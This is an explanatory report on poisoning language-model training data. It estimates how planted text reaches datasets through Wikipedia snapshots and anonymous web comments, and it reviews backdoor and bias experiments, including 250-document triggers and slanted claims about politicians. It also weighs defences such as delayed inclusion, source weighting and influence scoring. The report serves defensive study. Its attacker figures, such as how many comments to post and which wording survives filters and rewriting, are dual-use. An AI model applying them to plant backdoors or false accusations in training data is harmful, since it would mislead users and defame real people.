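Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has since changed how it produces snapshots, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new system alongside the old ones and to drop the mid-month snapshot, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new system is meant to guarantee a level of service, according to the Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Neither document mentions poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

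The Wikimedia Foundation's public download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now recommends the new files. However, the old system still produces the file of current articles that many existing tools read, and the Foundation has no plan to remove it. Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service, updates its full snapshots at the end of each day, Universal Time, according to its page *What are the advantages of using the Snapshot API*.

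Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances. Suppose each attempt on Velling's article has a 6.5% chance of success and no attempt affects the next. The chance that at least one snapshot in a year contains the bribe report is then 80% with 24 snapshots and 55% with 12. In practice, editors would probably block the account or lock the article after a few attempts, and a model's developer may well use a different month's snapshot. Still, by this calculation, a monthly schedule reduces the risk much less than a waiting period would.

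### Delaying inclusion without Wikimedia's help

A dataset maker can apply the second defence without waiting for Wikimedia, because the edit history is public. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly file that lists all edits since 2001 and marks those later reversed. The maker downloads a snapshot, waits for a later edition of the history, and checks whether the version of each article in the snapshot was reversed.

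Suppose the stranger added the bribe report to Velling's article at 2:10 on 1 June, the software copied the article at 2:25, and an editor restored the old text at 2:40. The snapshot contains the report, but the history that comes out in early July marks the 2:10 edit as reversed, so the maker replaces that version with the one before it. Waiting for the history delays the dataset by about a month, but it gives editors a month instead of fifteen minutes to make corrections.

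This check would miss some false text, because the marks the engineer counted appear only when an editor restores an earlier version exactly. An editor who deleted the false sentence by hand and corrected a spelling mistake at the same time would leave no such mark. The check may also flag a good edit that somebody reversed. For articles about living people, it is safer to have a person compare the two versions than to let software always choose the older one.

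### Comments on other people's pages

The rest of the web has no such edit history, and many sites let visitors add text. In July 2026, researchers described HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text would reach a finished training dataset. They applied it to comments on a sample of pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. In the sample, 372,883 pages had some way to comment, and 84,429 of those, about 3.4% of the whole sample, let people post without an account. WordPress, the most widely used blogging software, ran nearly four-fifths of the pages that didn't require an account.

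HalfLife multiplies three probabilities. The first, 0.034, is the chance that a page accepts a comment from anyone. The other two, 0.719 and 0.055, together give the chance that a posted comment survives the processing that turns web pages into training text:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of 100,000 pages chosen at random, about 3,400 would accept the comment, and about 130 would carry it into the dataset. In experiments by Anthropic and its partners, 250 planted documents were enough for one simple backdoor. An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get that many into the dataset. The researchers' introduction gives the success rate as 0.15%, but their results give 0.13%, which the three factors support. At 0.15%, the attacker would need about 167,000 attempts.

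Most of those attempts fail because the page doesn't accept comments, which an attacker could check beforehand. Once a comment is posted, its chance of reaching the dataset is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so getting 250 comments into the dataset would take about 6,300 posted comments. Comment spam on that scale is common, and a defender should plan for this number rather than the larger number of attempts.

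The estimate may be too high for other reasons. The researchers didn't post anything on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites' users. They tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, in a default configuration that allows anonymous comments, and inferred the rest from the code of archived pages. That code doesn't show whether a server blocks spam or holds comments for approval. They also used only Common Crawl's pages and the filters from Dolma 3, an openly published dataset. Large AI companies may crawl different pages and filter them differently.

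An attacker who chose pages carefully might do better than average. The makers of open datasets publish their sources and filtering software, so anyone can see which sites have passed the filters before. Nobody has measured how much this would help. The researchers also expect languages with little text online to be more exposed, since the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data.

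### What the filters removed

In the WordPress test, the software that extracts a page's main text kept the planted comment. A username above the comment was the only sign that the blogger hadn't written it.

The next filters remove duplicates, poor text and pages in unwanted languages. Removing duplicates is effective against someone who pastes the same paragraph everywhere, but much less effective against someone who has a language model reword it each time. In one example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the quality filter's minimum.

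These filters evaluate whole documents, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the page around it. This is consistent with a further experiment, in which a language model repeatedly revised planted comments using the results of earlier rounds, but didn't get significantly more of them past the filters. The comments included false scientific and medical claims and damaging falsehoods about public figures. The result is mildly reassuring about attackers who polish their wording, but it also means the filters weren't responding much to what the comments claimed.

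### Why advertisements failed

The researchers also tested whether someone could plant text by buying adverts, which networks such as Google's automatically place on other people's sites. They found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, but none contained a text advert and almost 93% were empty. The page holds only a short program that fetches an advert when a reader's browser runs it, and Common Crawl saves pages without running such programs.

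They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run them. Most slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them loaded the advert in a separate frame whose contents can't be read from the surrounding page. The crawler found readable text in 5.6% of slots, none of it written by an advertiser. Two-thirds of this text was topic links that Google inserts when it has no advert to show, and the rest was stray code.

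A defender can therefore give automatic advertising a low priority. The test didn't include sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text. A paid article about Velling on a regional news site would go through extraction like any other article.

### What survives when a model rewrites the text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite untidy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. HalfLife tested whether this also removes planted material. It inserted four kinds into documents that had already passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

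| Planted material | Documents | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| A trigger phrase attached to a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by an exact repetition of the question | 310 | 1.0% |

The rewriting kept the harmful exchanges in 70% of documents but nearly always dropped the trigger, which the backdoor needs to work. A model asked for good English removes nonsensical strings but keeps statements that make sense. The planted claims kept their question-and-answer layout in only 34.3% of documents, which matters if the layout helps make the planted text effective.

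If a developer trained only on rewritten text and the same survival rate applied, the 190,000 attempts would rise to about 290,000. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against crude backdoors but poorly against slanted claims. It could even make a slanted claim harder to spot later, because an angry comment about Velling would be rewritten in the neutral tone of an encyclopedia, perhaps without the username. However, the experiment compared brands, and a model might be more reluctant to restate an accusation against a named person.

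### Separating comments from articles

The most direct defence the researchers propose is for the extraction software to treat comments separately, either discarding them all or filtering them more strictly than the article. Since so many open pages run on WordPress, software that reliably recognised WordPress comment sections would solve most of the problem.

Discarding every comment would lose useful corrections and everyday language that articles lack. In a town without a newspaper, residents' comments may be the only place where anyone has answered the bribe report. A developer could instead remove only the comments that accuse a named person of wrongdoing, though this would also remove some accurate ones.

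A developer can also give less weight to pages that allow anonymous posting. If the training software samples these pages at a fifth of the usual rate, 250 planted documents become 50 on average. The articles on those pages lose the same weight, including those by careful local bloggers who left comments open. This method is less precise than extracting comments separately, but it is easier to apply because the software only needs to detect the comment form, not where each comment begins and ends.

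### Comparing successive crawls

The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as higher risk. For example, a blog post about Eastmere's old railway station might have 12 comments in a crawl from February 2023 and 15 in a crawl from November 2025. The defender can keep the post and the 12 older comments and look only at the three new ones. Two might be about the station, while the third says that the mayor took a bribe from a builder.

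One such comment could come from an angry resident, so the defender next searches the new comments on other pages for Velling's name. If 40 blogs about fishing, cookery and holidays all gained a comment about the mayor of Eastmere between the same two crawls, coordination is by far the most likely explanation. A filter that examines one document at a time would not find any of the 40 pages suspicious.

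If an old article hasn't changed, using the earliest copy avoids much of this work. This doesn't help with new pages, pages that earlier crawls missed, or comments that were already there at the first crawl. It also discards honest comments posted after that copy was made.

### What site owners can do

Website owners can require an account to comment, limit how fast a visitor can post, and use moderation software that flags repetitive or unusual comments. They have their own reason to do this, since readers also dislike spam. WordPress is so common that a change to its default settings could affect many sites at once.

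Based on the HalfLife figures, if half of the open WordPress pages stopped accepting anonymous comments, the share of open pages would fall from 3.4% to about 2.1%, and an attacker trying pages at random would need about 310,000 attempts instead of 190,000. An attacker who tried only open pages would still need about 6,300 posted comments and would still have plenty of pages to choose from. Moderation on the pages that stay open would affect both attackers. If page owners removed nine out of ten planted comments before a crawler arrived, the second attacker would need to post about 63,000 comments.

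## Estimating how far planted text shifts a trained model

Planted text can reach a training dataset without noticeably affecting the model. The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments in which the attacker had a very simple goal. Getting a model to say that the mayor of Eastmere took a bribe is a different task, and the evidence on it is weaker.

### What 250 documents were enough to do

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. In the rest, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half or twice that amount of text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens,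 and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each dataset.

The planted documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested this by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so random characters score high. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the average rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

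The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on both, even though the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest. According to Anthropic, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents, whether its dataset was half or double the standard size.

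Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other triggered behaviours. In one, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German. In the other, a model learned to comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Increasing the harmless fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed.

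The researchers did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

### Why the count can matter more than the percentage

A larger dataset might be expected to dilute the planted documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The trigger itself suggests another reason. An attacker can choose a phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, so nearly everything the model learns about what follows that phrase comes from the planted documents. The relevant share is

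planted documents ÷ (planted documents + other documents on the same subject)

For a unique trigger, this share is 250 ÷ (250 + 0), or 100%, in a dataset of any size. For a politician's name, the other documents are all the rest about that politician, and their number usually grows with the dataset. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. A direct test would use a trigger that also appears in many clean documents.

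The percentage of planted text does matter when the text has no particular message and only makes the data worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rose with the poisoning rate. The relative rise, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Both changed with model size and the stage of training. The number of planted documents alone would therefore not predict this kind of damage.

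### Planting a preference without a trigger

One of the four attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* is closer to the bribe report because it used no trigger. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger | Poisoning rates tested | Result after post-training |
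|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Persisted at 0.001% and above |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | 0.1% | Persisted |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | 0.1% | No measurable increase |
| Favour one side of a comparison | No | 0.1% | Persisted |

The harmful-request attack failed because, unexpectedly, the models never learned to answer such requests coherently, even before safety training. Post-training therefore had little to remove.

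For the attack without a trigger, the researchers chose 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones. They wrote 50 questions about each comparison, planted answers to 40 and kept 10 for testing. The planted answers to the factual questions were all wrong. Some of these questions were about people, such as whether Napoleon Bonaparte was born before Julius Caesar. After post-training, a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both.

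The researchers scored each model by checking whether it assigned a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring the planted side or to its opposite. Poisoned models of every size leaned towards the planted side on both kinds of question. This is good evidence that poisoning can change a preference without a trigger and that the change can survive post-training. But the score doesn't measure how often a model would produce the claim unprompted.

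The amount of planted text was also large. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the attacker supplied 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if divided equally. The researchers argue that 0.1% is practical because an attacker who altered every vulnerable Wikipedia article could reach up to 0.27% of a typical open dataset, but altering them all is unrealistic. The paper's figure of 0.001% applies only to the attack that makes a model output gibberish. The researchers didn't look for the lowest rate at which a preference would persist.

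### A smaller dose, before and after post-training

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested lower rates, using three pairs of competing companies. For Citroen and Renault, the test sentences included recommendations of Citroen over Renault and copies with the names swapped. The researchers measured how often the model gave higher probability to the version favouring the planted company. A model with no preference scores about 50%. Each planted preference had its own training run, and none of the 20 test items for each pair appeared in training.

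The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, it scored 52.5% without planted text and 71.5% when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, a shift of 19 percentage points. The researchers then post-trained the model on clean example answers and tested it again.

| Poisoning rate, by tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
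| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

A hundredfold increase in planted text added less than 8 points to the first shift and made no clear difference to the second. The test had 20 items for each of three pairs, so if each item counts once, 2.6 points is only one or two items out of 60, and the remaining preference may have been close to zero. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation or as questions and answers, the shift at 0.1% was 18.2 points before post-training and −0.3 points after.

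The results also suggest that the amount of planted text may matter even without a trigger. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be calculated for each run. The three rows below compare runs with similar amounts of planted text but poisoning rates that differ by a factor of ten. They show the shifts before post-training.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
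|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 280,000 | 65 million parameters: 9.5 points | 709 million parameters: 11.1 points |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 150 million parameters: 16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6 points | 709 million parameters: 17.6 points |

In two of the three comparisons, the shifts are within 2 points of each other. For these company preferences, the number of planted tokens seems to predict the effect on an untuned model better than the percentage does. A likely reason is that the clean models scored close to 50%, so they had almost no preference between Citroen and Renault from ordinary web text for the planted text to overcome.

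Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model. The planted comments in the study's web experiments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so this would take about 10,000 comments. If each posted comment had a 4% chance of reaching the dataset, an attacker would need to post about 250,000 to move one preference by 11 points, and post-training would remove most of that shift.

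### False claims that compete with true ones

A false statement about a well-documented subject competes with true statements about it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the ratio of false to true statements. They wrote true and false versions of 52 well-established facts in many styles, from social media posts to encyclopedia entries. They then continued training existing models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on these statements alone.

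| False share of the statements | Share of answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

When true and false statements were equally common, fewer than a third of the answers were false. The rest were correct or matched neither version. This supports the view that true text protects a model when it appears alongside false text. The change was often sudden, and a model could answer correctly at several checks in a row before switching.

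Poisoning shifted the models' answers about concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text more than their answers about specialised facts, which suggests that famous subjects are not safe. The original training data presumably included many statements that ice hockey players hit a puck, yet some models answered "ball" after poisoning. True text from an earlier stage of training may therefore give little protection if later training repeatedly contradicts it.

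Researchers who plant false facts to build models for safety tests also use far more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a planted fact typically took hold after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that implausible facts needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible facts but less well for implausible ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger generated 10,000 documents for each fact when they trained a separate model on it.

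The difference is smaller when measured in tokens. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of 500 tokens contain 1 million to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted. The studies that planted facts also trained on them after pretraining, which may well make each document more effective. These results don't establish a minimum for a false claim about a politician, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume 250 for other behaviours, which may need more or fewer documents.

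### When the planted text comes late in training

Developers often train a finished model further, to update it or adapt it to a particular use. The datasets for this are much smaller than those used in the original training, so the same number of planted documents makes up a much larger share.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers trained a model further on 100 passages containing the false claim, mixed with other text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, in prompts that didn't contain the claim.

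After training on the posts with false passages, 15 of 36 answers across three runs said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. The false passages made up 1.76% of 256,000 tokens, or about 4,500 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the planted text in the gibberish experiments. The effect also needed no trigger. The number of false answers varied between runs (5, 2 and 8 out of 12), and the results cover only one model and one family of claims.

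A second experiment tested the false number and the false wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson" instead of describing charges led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the inflated number and the correct legal wording led to no such claims. For a slanted claim about a person, changing "prosecutors investigated" to "police arrested" could matter more than inventing a sum of money.

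In another test, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about several countries' capitals, using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The models then answered yes-or-no questions in a game, and a fixed rule used their answers to choose a capital from eight cards. Compared with training on true statements, false training raised the share of games ending in the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A direct question can therefore greatly overstate how often a planted fact will affect a task that depends on it. Game accuracy sometimes fell by more than this increase, because the altered answers also led to other wrong cards.

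### Experiments with named politicians

The best-known early experiment on a living politician also used fine-tuning. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan and colleagues planted 52 examples in a fine-tuning dataset, 0.1% of the total. The share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The subject of the question acted as the trigger, so users didn't need to type an unusual phrase. The attacker needed access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is much harder to get than a web page or an expired domain.

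*PoisonForge* (2026) extended this kind of test to 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Ten biased examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data, produced the planted bias in an average of 38.8% of answers to the targeted task. The bias appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks. General test scores changed by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the bias.

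In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted favourable attitudes towards four main targets, including Ronald Reagan and Stalin. The effect survived all 11 data-cleaning methods they tested. To measure it, they asked models to name a favourite in some category and counted how often the answer was the target. After fine-tuning on entirely poisoned data, one model named Reagan 96% of the time, another 74% and a third 6%. After clean training, the rate was zero for all three.

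In this study, the percentage of planted examples mattered more than the count. When the target was Catholicism, 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This conflicts with the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues, who found that the count mattered. One difference is that they used a trigger, which the clean examples didn't contain, whereas every example in the later Catholicism experiment could affect the model's general attitudes.

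These experiments planted attitudes, and a model that calls a politician its favourite has not necessarily learned any false fact about that politician. None of the claims that Tian and Rizoiu tested concerned a real person. Any estimate of how planted text would affect a model's answers about a specific false accusation against a living politician therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from experiments on attitudes, company preferences and general facts.

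### Whether larger models resist better

In the company experiments, post-training removed more of the planted preference from larger models. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Larger models may learn more from the clean examples used in post-training, just as they may learn more from planted ones. They may also separate contexts better, so that a preference learned from web comments has less effect when the model answers in its chat format. In that case, the preference might remain and could reappear in another format. A developer could check by testing the post-trained model on plain text as well as in conversation. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the preference than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

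The trend may not continue. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that a preference persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, even after two stages of post-training. The study also used much less planted text for each comparison, about a million tokens compared with 52 million for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the same rate. So the amount of planted text can't explain why more of the preference survived, but differences in the post-training data might.

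| Source | Model sizes, in parameters | Planted behaviour | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | The same number of documents worked at every size |
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | 604 million to 7 billion | Preference in comparisons | No clear pattern |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preference between companies | Larger models kept less after post-training |
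| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 7 billion | False general knowledge | Similar at every size, highest at 7 billion |
| Tian and Rizoiu | 0.5 billion to 3 billion (one model family) | False capitals | Effect on the game fell from 14.4 to 3.1 points |
| *PoisonForge* | 2 billion to 32 billion | Bias in a particular task | No consistent relationship |
| Draganov and colleagues | Several sizes of one model family | Favourable attitude | Stronger in larger models |

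The results conflict, and the experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. The safest interpretation is that model size alone gives no protection. The largest model that any of these researchers poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger.

A developer can get better evidence about its own models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests including harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several poisoning rates, and measuring which ones remain at the end. A developer could do the same with invented preferences, such as for one fictional brand of paint over another. This would show how much of the planted text's effect survives the developer's own post-training, which no published experiment can establish.

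### The mayor and a head of government

The earlier invented example of Velling and a head of government can also show one way to estimate the risk. Suppose a pretraining dataset includes 250 planted pages of 500 tokens each, or 125,000 tokens, and all the pages accuse one of the two of taking a bribe.

| | Mayor | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages | 250 | 250 |
| Genuine pages about the person | 40 | 20,000 |
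| Planted share of all pages about the person | 86% | 1.2% |
| Planted pages needed for a 10% share | About 4 | About 2,200 |
| Planted pages needed for a 50% share | 40 | 20,000 |

Churina and colleagues found that models gave false answers 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements they trained on were false. The share of false statements about the head of government is far below 10%, and the share about Velling is between the 50% and 90% levels they tested. But their models trained only on the disputed facts. In an ordinary dataset, 290 pages about the mayor of a small town might be too few for the model to learn anything about her. The planted 125,000 tokens are also less than a third of the amount in the gibberish experiments, and they have no trigger to set them apart. In a model trained from scratch on the general web, they would most likely have a weak effect on answers about Velling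 that post-training reduces further, or no effect at all.

A regional publisher that adapts an existing model to local news would face a much greater risk than a large developer with 250 planted pages among billions. If the publisher's dataset contained 5,000 articles and 50 of them repeated the bribe report, the poisoning rate would be 1%, not far below the 1.76% in the bushfire experiment.

The 1.2% planted share for the head of government can also be misleading. Most of the 20,000 genuine pages concern elections, budgets and foreign visits, and nothing in them contradicts a claim about a bribe. If only 200 deal with the accusation or the person's finances, the planted pages make up 56% of the text on that subject (250 of 450). A model asked about the bribe would then have much less true text to draw on than one asked a general question about the head of government. A risk assessor should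 therefore calculate the planted share twice, once for all text about the person and once for text relevant to the specific claim.

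## Filtering training data and repairing a poisoned model

If planted pages make up 86% of the text about Velling, a developer can lower that share before training by removing some documents or sampling them less often. After training, the developer has to adjust the model or retrain it from scratch, which usually costs far more.

### Removing near-copies

Deduplication software looks for documents that share most of their wording. A common method splits each document into overlapping runs of, for example, five words. It then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. If the result is above a threshold such as 0.8, the software keeps only one of the documents. With some shortcuts, it can do this for billions of pages. It would reduce 40 pasted copies of the bribe report to one.

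Removing duplicate documents does little against reworded copies or a report hidden in an otherwise unique page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that a filter for duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

Deduplication can raise the share of planted documents. Suppose a news agency reports that prosecutors found nothing against Velling, and 30 regional papers print the agency's text unchanged. An attacker publishes ten differently worded versions of the bribe report, which make up 25% of the 40 documents. Deduplication leaves one copy of the agency's report and all ten false ones, so the planted share rises to 91%. The developer could sample the remaining copy more often because many outlets carried it, but would first have to check that the outlets had different owners.

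### Weighting by source

As well as giving open comment pages a lower weight, a developer can weight every source so that trusted sites appear in training more often than unfamiliar ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 genuine pages about Velling come from the *Courier* before its sale and have a weight of 1. The other ten are on local blogs and the 250 planted pages are on unfamiliar sites, all with a weight of 0.1. The planted pages then count as 25 and the genuine ones as 31, so the planted share falls from 86% to 45%.

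The method fails when an attacker controls a trusted source. If 50 of the 250 planted pages were on the resold *Courier* domain and kept its old weight of 1, the planted share would be 69%. A domain's weight should therefore apply only to the period when a particular owner held it, so someone has to maintain ownership records.

Relying only on moderated sources would remove a lot of material, even in a well-documented field like medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in one training dataset came from unmoderated web sources. Moderated sources also contain errors. TechSpot notes that PubMed, a curated database of medical research, includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

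### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as a drug and a disease linked by "treats". Software can pick out a claim in a text, look for the same relation in the graph and flag the claim if the relation isn't there.

The fullest test of this approach is a medical study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. As TechSpot describes it, the researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear over 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write false medical articles, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered data made more false statements about the targeted topics and more harmful statements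 about other medical subjects.

The researchers then tried much smaller amounts. In the vaccine experiment that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate. That is a share of all answers, so it presumably includes mistakes an unpoisoned model would also make. Artsi and colleagues say the 4.8% increase came from adversarial prompts, and ordinary questions might produce a smaller one.

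The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A benchmark covers a whole field, so a model can probably get a few topics badly wrong without much change to its score. Neither changes to the prompt nor training on example instructions repaired the models.

The knowledge graph did better, but the researchers used it to screen the models' answers, not the training documents. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Artsi and colleagues give its precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, as 81.3%, although their other figures imply 80.3%, so about one flag in five was wrong. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the screening works with any model, in near-real time and on consumer hardware. It doesn't remove the false claims from the model, so anyone who runs the model without the screening can still get them.

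### Why claims about politicians are harder to check

Medicine suits this method because many of its facts are general and change slowly. Experts have spent decades recording which drugs treat which diseases, so a claimed treatment that is missing from a good graph is suspicious.

A bribe is a single event, and no database lists every bribe that people have or haven't taken. A graph might record Velling's office, her party and the dates of her term. If the software flags every accusation missing from the graph, it will remove accurate reports of a conviction until someone updates the graph. If it flags only claims that contradict the graph, the bribe report will pass because the graph doesn't record that she took no bribe.

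Checking is more useful for the details around an accusation. If an article says a court convicted Velling in 2021, a court register can confirm or refute that, provided the register is public and complete. Software could also compare the legal terms in a report with the record, since an investigation, a charge and a conviction differ. An article that misleads by omission would still pass, because each statement in it is true.

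### Scoring documents by their influence

Influence scoring starts from a suspect answer and looks for the training documents that made it more likely. The standard estimate of a document's influence is

score = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the document's gradient, which lists how the model's error on the document changes as each parameter changes. The gradient for the suspect answer is g(a). The matrix H describes how the error on the training data curves as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for that error being more sensitive to some parameters than others. A high score means giving the document more weight in training would make the suspect answer more probable.

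An influence score doesn't depend on clumsy wording, so it can find fluent poisoned text that a quality filter would keep. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on models fine-tuned to write summaries, scoring each training example by its average influence on 1,000 clean documents. The highest-scoring 20% of the examples contained 87–89% of the poisoned ones, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. At the same rates, if a publisher had 50 planted articles among 5,000, about 44 of them would be in the top 1,000, but the top 20% of a billion documents would be 200 million.

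The computing required is a serious obstacle because the method needs a gradient for every document it scores. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), the researchers tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, because using all the parameters would have taken too much memory and computing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) suggests calculating the scores on a smaller model in place of the large one.

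*IF-GUIDE* also found that standard scores often missed the training text behind toxic output. High-scoring documents tended to contain common harmless words and punctuation, and removing these documents could damage the model. Scoring each token separately helped because a long document may contain only one harmful sentence.

The main difficulty for Velling is that a document can be influential without being false. An honest article about the bribery allegation and her denial uses many of the same words as the false report, so it may also get a high influence score. Someone still has to read the top-ranked documents. The choice of attribution method may matter too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type can give an incomplete picture, and that a dishonest investigator could pick whichever type supports a preferred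 conclusion.

### What a good filter does to a billion documents

Suppose a dataset contains one billion documents, of which 10,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes 9,000 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so only about one in 1,100 of the removed documents is poisoned. At one minute per document, checking everything the filter flagged would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

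For comparison, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a filter for image-and-text data caught 98.4% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. The table applies those rates to the same billion documents and adds a hypothetical filter with far fewer false alarms.

| Poisoned documents caught | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
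| 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 98.4% | 5.4% | 160 | 54 million |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Losing 1% of the clean data would probably have little effect on a model's general ability. The 1,000 poisoned documents the first filter misses are the greater concern. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for their gibberish backdoor, although that number doesn't apply to slanted claims. To leave fewer than 250 of the 10,000, a filter would have to catch more than 97.5% of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise concludes that filters would need to catch nearly everything.

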